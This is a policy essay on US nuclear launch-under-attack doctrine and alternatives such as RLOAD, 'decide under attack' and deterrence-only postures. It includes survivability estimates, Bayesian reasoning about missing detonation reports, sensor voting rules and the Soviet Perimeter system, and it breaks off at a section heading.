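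In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, tried to define how much evidence would be enough to launch. They used the phrase "launch under attack assessment" because they wanted more than a satellite warning, and they asked whether a president should first have "confirmed reports" of explosions on US soil. They favoured building the capability as a deterrent but advised against announcing a policy. They did not think preserving the land-based missiles was important enough to justify such a dangerous commitment.

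Pentagon analysts reached a similar view in 1978, writing that a credible option to launch under attack might add to Soviet uncertainty but was no substitute for a less vulnerable missile force. They thought a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Brown accepted launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. On 1 October 1979, a version limited to Minuteman missiles entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan.

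Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, a military aide on Brzezinski's staff, urged Brzezinski that autumn to have it removed. Odom had three objections:

- Tactical warning was "just not good enough" to establish that an enemy was attacking the US land-based missiles.
- Planners had aimed the option at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, so it would achieve little and could provoke a major Soviet response.
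- If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first could destroy many of the arriving US warheads, an effect called fratricide.

The Archive's editors think the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk. A few weeks later, the sensors exposed the November 1979 false alarm as an error, which counts partly against Odom's complaint about them. The point about empty silos is harder to answer. Speed matters most when the target might move or fire, and a silo that has already fired is no longer a threat unless the enemy has held missiles back or can reload.

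President Carter's 1980 directive on the use of nuclear weapons said that launch on warning was not US policy, but it called for pre-planned options to fire vulnerable missiles. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, in 1981, said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It told planners to leave Moscow with "strong uncertainty" about the US response, and to be ready to launch bombers on warning because they could be recalled. It did not rule out launch under attack, and during the 1980s planners widened that option from Minuteman missiles to include bombers and submarine missiles.

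Proof of a detonation seems to have become less important over those years. According to Blair, senior commanders with advance authority to launch once had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. Blair believes such safeguards weakened after launch under attack became part of the war plan.

Opinion outside government divided over the same issues. The physicist Richard Garwin saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, in an article in the winter 1979–80 issue of *International Security*. Fred Iklé, who had opposed it as "accident prone" while in the Ford administration, warned in the *Washington Post* in 1980 of a growing risk of accidental war. John Steinbruner wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1984, when hints that the Pentagon had adopted the option were prompting a series of critical assessments. Blair studied it for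 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but the Pentagon classified his study so highly that the Archive has been unable to find it.

### The position in force in 2026

Later presidents disliked the posture but kept it. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack. By 2001, Congress had for some years barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own.

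The 2018 review commits the United States to keep part of its force on alert every day and to "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". It rejects the phrase "hair-trigger alert" because several layers of control stand between a warning and a launch. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) confirms that President Biden kept the option. It reports that planners allow five minutes for the launch sequence, and that the White House convenes an emergency conference once sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". The conference can therefore begin before anyone has established that the warning is real.

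The Trump administration is rewriting nuclear strategy through a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). Officials previewed it in August 2026. They plan more options for limited regional use and less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they can strike (Arms Control Association, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*, 2026). In November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley called on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

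None of the announced changes concerns launch under attack, so the option described in 2018 appears to stand. The review could still weaken the case for it. If US strategic forces no longer have to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, one of the three reasons Chambers and colleagues give for speed matters less.

### How many weapons would survive

Public figures can help test the claim that waiting for a detonation would lose too much. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has 400 warheads on land-based missiles, about 970 on submarine missiles and 300 at bomber bases. The navy's 14 missile submarines carry an average of 90 warheads each, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At that average, 14 submarines would carry 1,260 warheads. The estimate of 970 is much lower, presumably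 because some submarines are in overhaul without missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* supports the average, with treaty figures for September 2022 that list 981 warheads on 220 missiles, or about 89 warheads for a submarine with 20 missiles.

The number of submarines at sea is the least certain figure. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, an online summary, puts it at four or five. If a surprise attack destroyed every submarine in port and every bomber on the ground, but the enemy could not find the submarines at sea, those submarines would still carry 360 to 450 warheads.

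How many missiles survive in their silos depends on how the enemy attacks and how well its weapons work. If it aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an independent chance p of destroying its silo, the expected number of surviving missiles is 400 × (1 − p)².

| What happens to the silo missiles | Left in silos or launched | At sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack destroys all of them | 0 | 360–450 | 360–450 |
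| Two warheads per silo, each 80% effective | 16 | 360–450 | 376–466 |
| Two warheads per silo, each 50% effective | 100 | 360–450 | 460–550 |
| Half survive | 200 | 360–450 | 560–650 |
| The president launches all of them before impact | 400 | 360–450 | 760–850 |

Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive. On this simple model, 200 survivors would mean that each incoming warhead had less than a 30 per cent chance of destroying its silo. That may be right, but it is a fairly optimistic assumption to plan around. Supporters of land-based missiles make a similar claim. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* says the silos can survive all but multiple high-yield strikes, so an attacker would have to use a nearly prohibitive number of weapons on them. If the silos are that hard to destroy, the president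 has less reason to launch the missiles on warning.

Even the worst case leaves a very large force. Apart from a small number of low-yield weapons, each submarine warhead has a yield of at least 90 kilotons, nearly five times that of the 1952 Nevada test. Some missiles would fail. In the 1960s the Air Force planned on needing 1.67 Minuteman missiles for each one that worked. If today's submarine missiles were no more reliable, 215 to 270 warheads would still reach their targets. In a crisis the navy could send more submarines to sea, and crews could arm the bombers and take off without committing the country to war.

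So the United States could lose up to 400 warheads by waiting, about half of what it would otherwise have left. That loss would matter militarily, especially to a government that wants to cover targets in both Russia and China. The country could still retaliate unless an enemy had learned to find its submarines, in which case each submarine lost would mean losing about 90 more warheads. Even Chambers and colleagues, who want to keep prompt launch, call the US posture "highly survivable".

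### Whether anyone could give the order

Surviving submarines are of little use if nobody with authority can reach them. This is the stronger argument against waiting, and it holds however many warheads survive. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. They also warn that, in a large attack, a president might lose contact with the forces and be unable to respond afterwards.

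An attack on the command system could also be too fast for launch on warning. In mid-1981 defense officials studied whether that system could carry out a launch under attack. In one scenario, with US forces already on high alert, attacks on command and communications came only 3.5 minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The officials rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low". Partly for this reason, the Reagan administration then spent heavily on better communications, so the rating may not describe the present system. But a missile fired from close to the coast still leaves very little time.

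Launch on warning therefore helps in the cases between these extremes, when the attack is slow enough for the president to decide but would destroy the command system on arrival. Falcone and colleagues argue that an order that takes effect after a delay would cover those cases more safely. Retired Admiral James Winnefeld proposed this approach, called "decide under attack". The president could cancel the order if no weapons arrived, and the forces would still have their instructions if the president died. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy or a terrorist group might fake a warning convincingly across several systems and then cut communications so that the cancellation never arrived. They think this would probably fail, because other means of communication should still work if there were no real explosions.

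Another answer is to make sure someone else can decide. The Pentagon analysts of 1978 noted that even a launch under attack would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if contact with the president failed. With such a system, a president could wait for the first detonation without making the whole response depend on surviving it. Chambers and colleagues recommend prioritizing the survival of both the forces and their command links, so that a president is less likely to feel pressed to launch before losing them.

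## The case for retaliating only after a detonation is detected

Supporters of launch on warning worry that the first explosions could leave a president unable to retaliate. Phillips and a co-author, Steven Starr, who trained in nuclear engineering, proposed a policy they call RLOAD to address that worry without risking a launch on a false alarm. Crews would prepare to fire while the incoming missiles were still in flight, but would fire only after sensors detected a nuclear explosion.

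### How RLOAD would work

Phillips's comments in the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning* set out the procedure:

1. Officers judge that a missile warning has a serious chance of being real. They warn the president and alert the launch crews.
2. While the missiles still appear to be on their way, the president chooses a prepared attack plan and orders retaliation "subject to the attack being real".
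3. The general in command tells the crews to begin the launch procedure at once. They complete every step except turning their keys.
4. If sensors report a nuclear explosion, the crews turn their keys. Phillips believed the missiles would leave within a few seconds.
5. If the predicted arrival time passes and a short further wait brings no explosion, the crews reverse their preparations and return to peacetime readiness.

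The US system already sends detonation reports to command posts. In *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, Phillips and Starr (2006) propose also sending them directly to the launch silos, so that crews could still act if the attack destroyed the command posts. They count this among the "relatively small changes" the policy needs.

The change may be bigger than Phillips and Starr suggest. ICADS operators reject false signals that the software lets through. If the crews received unscreened signals, a lightning flash during a false warning might set off a launch. If they received only signals that an operator had approved, a launch would require that operator and the ground station to survive. Phillips and Starr do not specify which arrangement they want.

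The crews also need codes to unlock the weapons. These codes come with the launch order, from one of about eight high-level command centres (Blair, Sleight and Foley, *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, 2018). An attack might destroy those centres, so under RLOAD the crews would probably need the codes before the first explosion. During a serious false warning, many crews would then have a valid order and working codes for several minutes, and only the instruction to wait would keep them from launching.

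### Why Phillips and Starr want no treaty

Phillips and Starr argue that deterrence requires only that an attacker cannot be sure of escaping retaliation. They estimate in *Eliminate Launch on Warning* that 5 per cent of the 2,000 warheads each side then kept ready to launch could destroy the other country. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to disable more than 95 per cent of them within half a minute of the first explosion. Phillips thought this inconceivable, because the attacking missiles and the target silos are both spread over wide areas and the missiles' flight times would differ.

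Proponents of retaliatory launch only after detonation (RLOAD) do not want anyone to verify the policy, because without verification a government planning a surprise attack would have to allow for the possibility that its enemy still launched on warning. If inspectors had confirmed that the enemy would wait, the attacker might feel more confident. A president could therefore adopt RLOAD by executive decision, without negotiating with Moscow. But Russia would get no reassurance from an American change that it could not confirm.

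Phillips and Starr say that the risk of accidental war from a false warning would fall by about half if one country adopted RLOAD and to zero if both did. The first figure assumes that both countries are equally likely to launch by mistake. But they also report that Russia had to rely on a single warning system much of the time because its satellite fleet was incomplete. If that made a Russian mistake more likely than an American one, adopting RLOAD only in the United States would have removed less than half the risk.

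The claim of zero risk is also too strong. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* describes how a false alarm could lead to war. One country raises its readiness while it checks the alarm. The other detects this and raises its own readiness, and the first takes that response as confirmation of the original alarm. RLOAD would not prevent this escalation, because crews would make the same preparations as under launch on warning. It would only prevent a false missile warning from leading directly to a launch.

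### How RLOAD differs from de-alerting

De-alerting means physically changing weapons so that nobody can launch them quickly, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. RLOAD changes the orders and leaves the weapons ready.

Phillips and Starr accept that de-alerting would do more than RLOAD, because it would also reduce the danger of an unauthorised launch or an impulsive decision by a leader. But they think it would take years to arrange, because both countries would want equal delays for every type of long-range missile, including those on submarines, and continual inspections to confirm the delays. They propose RLOAD as protection in the meantime.

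An advantage of RLOAD is that a president could adopt it in an afternoon. But a successor could drop it just as quickly, and in a crisis the same president could reverse the order within minutes. If warheads were kept in storage instead, crews would have to fetch them first and could not launch on warning even if the president ordered it.

### Leaving the decision until after the evidence

Under RLOAD, the president decides before the explosion, and a sensor signal then starts the launch. Other proposals would also have leaders wait for better evidence, but treat a detonation as one of the things leaders should weigh.

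Falcone and colleagues consider two mistakes a president could make, failing to respond to a real attack and ordering an irreversible strike after a false warning. To guard against both, they propose "decide under attack", a delayed order that the president can cancel. The order might cover only submarines and land-based missiles, with bombers kept on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. During the delay, the president could also make the strike smaller or wait for evidence about who fired. That evidence could be a confirmed impact or agreement among more sensors.

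If communications go silent, an RLOAD crew stands down, whereas a crew with a delayed order carries it out unless it receives a cancellation. The delayed order therefore protects the country's ability to retaliate if an attack cuts all communications, but RLOAD is much safer if a false warning coincides with a communications failure.

Blair and colleagues would remove the need for any order before impact. Under their "deterrence-only" posture, a warning of attack would lead staff to move the president to safety instead of asking for a decision. Blair and colleagues estimate that a president has about ten minutes to get clear of the White House, and argue that a president cannot easily join a secure conference while hurrying to a helicopter. Leaders would then decide over hours or days from a protected command post. If the president died, a constitutional successor would decide.

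The proposal can allow so much time because the United States would stop aiming at enemy missiles. It would instead target leadership facilities, power stations, refineries, and transport and banking networks, none of which an enemy can fire or quickly move. The proposal counts 445 aiming points and estimates that conventional and cyber weapons could cover 30 per cent of them. Five new submarines would carry 640 warheads, with three submarines and 384 warheads normally at sea. The United States would retire its silo missiles and keep 40 bombers in reserve.

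| | RLOAD | Decide under attack | Deterrence-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the president does before impact | Orders retaliation on condition that the attack is real | May order a delayed strike | Leaves for a protected command post |
| What starts the launch | A detonation signal | The end of the delay, unless the president cancels | A later order, based on all the evidence |
| What happens if the president is cut off | Crews fire when they receive a detonation signal | Crews carry out the delayed order | A successor decides |
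| What happens if the sensors miss a real attack | Crews stand down | The strike goes ahead unless the president cancels it | Leaders rely on other evidence |

Blair and colleagues also disagree with Phillips and Starr about de-alerting. They think the United States could take all its weapons off high alert whatever Russia did, because submarines that survive can retaliate a day or more later. In the near term, they would block the silo missiles' launch circuits, so that maintenance crews would have to re-enter the silos to restore them, and have submarines need 24 to 72 hours to prepare a launch. The Pentagon objects that both sides might rush back to alert in a crisis, which might tempt the faster one to strike. Blair and colleagues reply that winning the race would gain nothing while the other side could still retaliate.

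That reply seems right as long as the submarines and the links to them survive, and the links are harder to protect. Blair and colleagues describe the existing command network as vulnerable to a small number of enemy weapons, and say that repairing it will need determination "never before seen in the history of the program". Their posture is safer than RLOAD if the government completes those repairs. Until then, RLOAD has the advantage that it might work with the current network.

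### The silence of 28 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gave the US military two chances to see whether a predicted explosion would happen. When American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, the large missile-warning radars all faced north. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes at length from *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, on how the Air Force filled the gap. The Air Force turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba on 24 October. Radars at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were supposed to provide an independent check, but the Laredo radar did not start operating until 28 October.

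On 26 October a Titan II missile appeared on the Moorestown screens. The Air Force had launched it from Florida as a test and nobody had told the radar crew. The operators expected no more than five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact in the southern United States. In this case, a few tense minutes of further tracking were enough to show them that the missile was heading south-east, away from the country.

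Two days later the radar operators themselves raised the alarm. Phillips, who follows Sagan where accounts differ, writes that shortly before 9 a.m. a satellite came over the horizon while operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba. The confused operators told NORAD by voice line that they expected an impact 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9:02 passed, word came that nothing had exploded, and the Moorestown operators explained the mistake. They had not been told about the satellite because the facility that normally notified them had been given other work during the crisis.

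At 5:26 that afternoon the Laredo radar, which had only just started work, produced another false warning when its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD believed the warning came from the more reliable Moorestown station, and Moorestown did not correct it. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the warning, no one had reported an impact, and officers gave the warning "low credence".

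It is unclear how NORAD learned that nothing had exploded near Tampa. Phillips writes only that "it was reported", without naming a person or an instrument. The report could have come from the Bomb Alarm System, whose flash detectors were already operating, or someone might have telephoned Florida. The Air Force was also developing an automatic network to report detonations, but it is an unlikely source because its prototype was meant to cover only the Washington area, according to NORAD's history of the second half of 1962.

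The answer would affect how strong the case is. A working flash detector that shows no flash is good evidence that no bomb has exploded. A lack of telephone calls is much weaker evidence, because an explosion might have cut the lines. For Laredo, Phillips mentions only the lack of any report, and for Moorestown the operators' explanation may have mattered as much as the lack of reports. Both warnings also concerned only one or two missiles that were minutes away, so waiting had very little downside.

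The official report on the operation recorded no serious false warnings and recommended using the same radars in any future crisis. But Sagan found at least three false warnings by reading log books and unit histories and interviewing participants. Official summaries may therefore be a poor guide to how often officers have waited for a predicted detonation that did not occur.

### How much silence can prove

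Suppose officers think a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that, if the attack is real, there is a 2 per cent chance that no detonation report gets through. A false warning is always followed by silence, if false detonation signals are left aside. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was real, given silence, is:

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.0002

That is about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 100 before the predicted arrival time. But the result depends heavily on both starting figures, which are only illustrative. The table shows the results for other starting figures.

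| Chance that the warning is real, before the arrival time | After silence, if 2% of real attacks go unreported | After silence, if 50% go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 450 | 1 in 19 |
| 50% | 1 in 51 | 1 in 3 |

In peacetime, if working sensors detect no detonation, that is very close to proof that none has occurred. It is much weaker evidence in a severe crisis, when a real attack is most likely, because the enemy may have attacked the sensors.

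The size of the expected attack also affects what a lack of detonation reports implies. If warning sensors show hundreds of warheads, it is implausible that they all failed to explode for separate reasons. A real attack of that size would go completely unreported only if a failure affected every report at once, such as the loss of the satellites or their ground links. A single missile, however, might carry a warhead that fails. The lack of a report would then wrongly suggest that no one had fired, although there would still be no explosion to retaliate for.

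New weapons complicate the timing. Blair and colleagues point out that missiles and warheads able to change course make it harder to predict where an attack will land. If the predicted time is wrong, crews could stand down just before the first explosion. Their missiles would still be on alert, so they could start again, but they would need another order, and the attack might have destroyed the command posts that could send it. A longer wait would reduce this danger but keep crews one step from launch for longer.

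### If the attack damages the sensors

Phillips admitted that damage to satellites might be "a weak point" in the proposal. An enemy could set off nuclear weapons several hundred kilometres up to produce a powerful electromagnetic pulse, which might disable communications and perhaps the satellites that report detonations.

His main answer is that an attacker would have to be sure of complete success. The United States has shielded its military equipment, seawater protects submarines and their missiles from the pulse, and half a dozen warheads getting through would be a disaster for the attacking country. Another answer, which he does not give, is that the explosions that cause the pulse are themselves nuclear detonations, and US satellites carry sensors designed to detect explosions in space. A single report that got through before the damage was done could satisfy the condition for a launch.

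This does not help against an attacker who blinds the satellites without a nuclear explosion. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Russia and China could already jam American satellites and were a few years from being able to destroy them directly. Blair and colleagues also worried that intruders might corrupt or delete warning data. In either case, the crews would hear nothing and stand down during a real attack.

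RLOAD needs an extra rule for interpreting silence from the detonation sensors. Crews should be able to tell a working sensor that has detected nothing from one that has stopped reporting. If the detonation system failed shortly before the predicted arrival time, the silence would be suspicious, and a person with access to other evidence would have to decide what to do.

### If a false detonation follows a false warning

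RLOAD fails in the other direction if a false missile warning is followed by a false detonation signal. This should happen by chance only extremely rarely. Suppose there is one serious false warning a year, crews wait ten minutes for a detonation each time, and the system produces one false detonation report a year. By the same arithmetic as for overlapping satellite and radar alarms, a false report would fall within one of those waits about once in 50,000 years.

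A shared cause would make the overlap much more likely. The National Security Archive records that a simulated attack reached NORAD's live displays in November 1979, and a fuller simulation might also show explosions when the imaginary missiles were due. If the same computers handled missile warnings and detonation reports, the crews could see a warning followed by detonations, which is exactly the sequence they were waiting for. Sending signals directly from the detectors to the silos would avoid those computers, but it could also bypass the operators who recognise lightning and sensor faults.

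Detonation alarms have given false signals. Phillips reports that during the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, two bomb alarms in different cities indicated explosions because of circuit errors. No missile warning accompanied them, and the military apparently did not go on alert. Under RLOAD, these false signals would not have caused a launch on their own, because crews act on a detonation signal only after the president has given the conditional order.

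### Orders given in advance

Under the policy, a president is still expected to order nuclear retaliation within minutes, based on a missile warning. Blair and colleagues say that the present procedure tends to "jam" presidents, pressing them to approve a nuclear response quickly. They add that STRATCOM tries to get a head start, sometimes by beginning the procedure before a missile has left its launch pad.

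Phillips thought RLOAD would relieve much of this pressure, because the president would know that a false warning could not lead to a launch. It probably would, but it would also make the order easier to give. A president who would have refused to launch on doubtful evidence might well agree to a conditional launch on the same evidence. A conditional order does little harm if there are no missiles, but it could do enormous harm if a single missile has been fired by accident or by an unauthorised crew and its warhead explodes.

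Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film *A House of Dynamite* depicts a similar problem. A single missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, and some of the president's advisers want a decision before it lands. One warhead could not destroy the submarines at sea or more than a few silos, so the president would lose almost nothing militarily by waiting. But a conditional order would be a poor way to wait, because the explosion would trigger a launch against whichever country the president had guessed was responsible.

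A stricter order would reduce the danger by requiring several detonations, at places and times that matched the missile tracks, before any crew turned its keys. For a small attack, the president could give no advance order and decide afterwards, as Blair and colleagues recommend. Phillips and Starr's reason for firing within seconds applies only to an attack large enough to destroy most of the land-based force.

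Phillips also asked, "Is it wise to retaliate at all?", because retaliation cannot stop warheads already on their way and may provoke a second salvo. He valued the threat of retaliation only because it might prevent an attack, and once an attack had begun, deterrence had failed. His RLOAD procedure leaves no time to answer the question, since the missiles would launch a few seconds after the first explosion. A president who wanted to reconsider at that point would need a way to withdraw the order before the crews turned their keys.

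## The case for relying on automatic detection

Under RLOAD, crews fire when a detonation signal reaches them. The policy fails if the sensors miss a real explosion or if the people reading the sensors don't believe what they see. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley worry about both failures, especially disbelief, in their 2018 War on the Rocks article *Bolt Out of the Blue*. Nuño is a naval officer with several tours in nuclear command and control, and Standley managed research on space-based detonation sensors for the Department of Energy.

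### The end of the track

A missile track does not show what the missile carries. STRATCOM has wanted long-range missiles with conventional warheads, so even a real inbound missile might not mean nuclear war. According to Nuño and Standley, an infrared track that ends in a flash with the right mix of light, radio pulse and radiation proves that a nuclear weapon has exploded.

Nuño and Standley treat infrared and detonation sensors as two independent sources that can together confirm an attack. In the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes summarises, the two sources are infrared and radar, which together can confirm an attack before impact. Requiring confirmation from both infrared and detonation sensors before a launch would mean waiting for an explosion, as Phillips and Starr propose. Nuño and Standley do not draw that conclusion, and they welcome the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's decision to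 keep the option of prompt launch.

Their example of disbelief is Pearl Harbor. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two army privates, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, saw a radar echo that suggested more than 50 aircraft, 137 miles out. Lockard tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the echo to headquarters. Headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17s, but they were part of a Japanese force of 353.

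Nuño and Standley think a watch officer could dismiss a detonation signal in the same way. Many operators do not believe an attack could come without a crisis first, and their training does little to change this. Planners script the big exercises months ahead, and the scenario usually builds from political friction to a higher alert and then an exchange of weapons. An enemy could exploit this disbelief by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. It could also cause a string of false alarms beforehand, so that nobody wanted to raise another.

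They propose training the operators better and do not suggest removing them. They want unannounced exercises that combine a cyber-attack, disinformation and a simulated nuclear strike. The designers would have to keep these exercises well away from the live system, because the simulated attack of November 1979 caused a real alert.

Operators also have decent grounds for scepticism. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has so far been false, so officers who looked for a harmless explanation have been right each time. That record is weak evidence of how they would perform in a real attack, but it makes their doubt hard to dismiss as complacency.

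### Silent sensors and voting rules

Software can lose a true signal before any operator can assess it. Nuño and Standley report that insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". If each sensor can report on its own, adding sensors makes detection more likely. But if the ground software requires detections from several sensors, as ICADS can, it won't report an explosion that too few of them register, and the programme needs more sensors to compensate.

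A simple calculation shows how large the loss can be. Take four sensors, each with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real explosion and a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal on any one day. Assume that they err independently. If any one of them may trigger a report, the system misses an explosion only when all four miss it:

Detection = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%

False reports = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% a day

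If three must agree, the chance of a report is the chance that exactly three respond plus the chance that all four do:

Detection = (4 × 0.9³ × 0.1) + 0.9⁴ = 94.8%

False reports = (4 × 0.01³ × 0.99) + 0.01⁴ = about 4 in a million a day

| Sensors that must agree | Real explosions detected | Chance of a false report in a day | Average time between false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.99% | 3.9% | 25 days |
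| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 0.06% | 4.6 years |
| 3 of 4 | 94.8% | 4 in a million | 690 years |
| 4 of 4 | 65.6% | 1 in 100 million | 270,000 years |

With four sensors, requiring a second to confirm the first barely reduces detection and cuts false reports by a factor of about 67. Requiring all four to agree is a serious danger because it misses a third of real explosions. Adding sensors fixes this problem: with six sensors and a rule that three must agree, detection rises to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of a false report is still only about 20 in a million per day.

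Nuño and Standley suspect that this fix suits the suppliers. Organisations that provide the sensors and ground equipment sometimes also do the systems engineering, although regulations forbid it, and engineers in that position tend to conclude that the programme needs more of their own organisation's products. Nuño and Standley want a systems engineer with no financial stake in the equipment. They also want the Pentagon to move the mission to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles. Under Air Force Space Command, detonation detection ranked 14th out of 15 space priorities in 2012.

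The syndrome is less well documented than the neglect. Nuño and Standley name no explosion or test that the software missed and give no figures for lost detections. They also say that the system has an "extremely low probability of false alarm". The voting rule is probably a large part of the reason, and a looser rule would allow more false alarms.

### Why independence is the weak assumption

The figures in the table depend on the four sensors' errors being independent. But lightning that several satellites can see, or a fault in shared software, could affect all four at once. If one in ten of each sensor's false signals had such a shared cause, the three-sensor rule would produce a false report about every 1,000 days instead of every 690 years. Requiring the fourth sensor would hardly help, because the shared cause would trigger that one too.

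Sensors can also all miss the same explosion. A very small one might not leave a clear double flash in any satellite's record, and jamming or the loss of a ground station could cut off data from all the satellites. If such shared failures occurred in 5 per cent of real attacks, no voting rule could detect more than 95 per cent of attacks. These common-cause failures are one reason the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of notes on Sagan's work, warns that too much redundancy can make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely. Adding sensors also produces more conflicting readings and complicates data processing.

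The right voting rule also depends on what else the operator knows. Suppose that an officer puts the chance of a surprise attack on any given day at one in a million, and that three of the four sensors report an explosion. Even if the sensors are independent, the chance that the report is real is only about one in five:

(0.000001 × 0.948) / (0.000001 × 0.948 + 0.000004) = 0.19

An officer who hesitated would be reasoning quite well. Now suppose that a missile warning has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and that a single sensor reports a flash during the ten minutes around the predicted impact. The chance that any of the four gives a false signal in those ten minutes is about 0.028 per cent, so the chance that the attack is real jumps to 97 per cent:

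(0.01 × 0.9999) / (0.01 × 0.9999 + 0.99 × 0.00028) = 0.97

This supports part of what Nuño and Standley want. Software that discarded the lone report would throw away very good evidence, at least if the sensors are independent. It would be better for the computers to pass on how many sensors agree, and whether the time and place match a missile track, than to apply one fixed rule and report nothing when it isn't met. But Nuño and Standley worry most about a surprise attack, where there may be no track to match, and the case for a strict rule is strongest there.

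### Making the detonation data public

Nuño and Standley's most unusual proposal is to stop encrypting the data from the detonation sensors on GPS satellites. The military now relies on a few expensive ground stations the size of tractor-trailers to receive it. The sensors transmit in the same frequency band as the navigation signals, which were also secret at first. The US government opened the navigation signals to the public after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and manufacturers then made receivers small enough for phones. Nuño and Standley think opening the detonation data could have the same result.

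Proponents of automatic detection expect several benefits. After an attack, people could combine the sensor data with weather forecasts to see where fallout was heading. In peacetime, forecasters could use the radio pulses from lightning to track hurricanes. If India and Pakistan were close to war and a solar storm caused a power cut, both governments could check that no nuclear explosion was responsible.

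The obvious objection to automatic detection is that it could raise false alarms. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile alert to phones across the state. Nuño and Standley admit that the detonation system could make a mistake, but they argue that governments do not withhold tsunami warnings for that reason. The comparison is a bit weak, because a false tsunami warning leads to a needless evacuation, while a false detonation report during an India–Pakistan crisis might lead someone to retaliate.

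They also don't specify which data the government would release. If it published only reports that had passed through ICADS and its operators, the public would depend on the same stations as before. If it published the raw signals, which are mostly lightning and other noise, every phone company and foreign government would have to choose its own voting rule, and some would choose a bad one.

An attacker could also use public data to see which of its warheads had exploded, and fire again at the targets that had escaped. Nuño and Standley mention damage assessment only as a benefit, because an enemy that could measure its own losses might stop fighting. Public data could also be forged, although a digital signature would make it hard to fake while still letting anyone read it. Nuño and Standley's strongest argument is that more receivers would make the system harder to destroy. The military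 could get much of that benefit by building small receivers for its own units, without publishing any data.

### How Perimeter works

Nuño and Standley would improve the evidence but leave the decision to people. Soviet designers went further with Perimeter, a backup command system in which detected nuclear explosions are one of the conditions for retaliation. Blair described Perimeter to American readers in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it.

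Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. American presidents had the same fear and gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair (2014) writes in *MAD Fiction* that such delegation was unthinkable in the Soviet Union's centralised political culture, so the Soviet leadership dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

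The accounts by Blair and Podvig suggest this sequence:

1. The leadership activates the system in advance, during a crisis or after a warning. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command does this by authorising a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met. In Blair's, the General Staff sends a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. The reserve post loses contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
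3. Sensors detect nuclear explosions. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and air-pressure data.
4. The post sends a launch order to special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles in their silos and on mobile launchers.

Phillips and Starr point out that Perimeter cannot launch on warning, because no launch can go through it without positive detonation signals. In this respect it resembles RLOAD. But an RLOAD crew that hears nothing stands down, whereas in Perimeter, silence from Moscow is part of the evidence that an attack has succeeded.

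The conditions are less independent than they look, because one nuclear explosion in central Moscow, whoever set it off, could kill the leadership, cut its communications and trigger the sensors. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. No public evidence shows whether the people at a reserve post would have been as restrained.

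### How automatic Perimeter was

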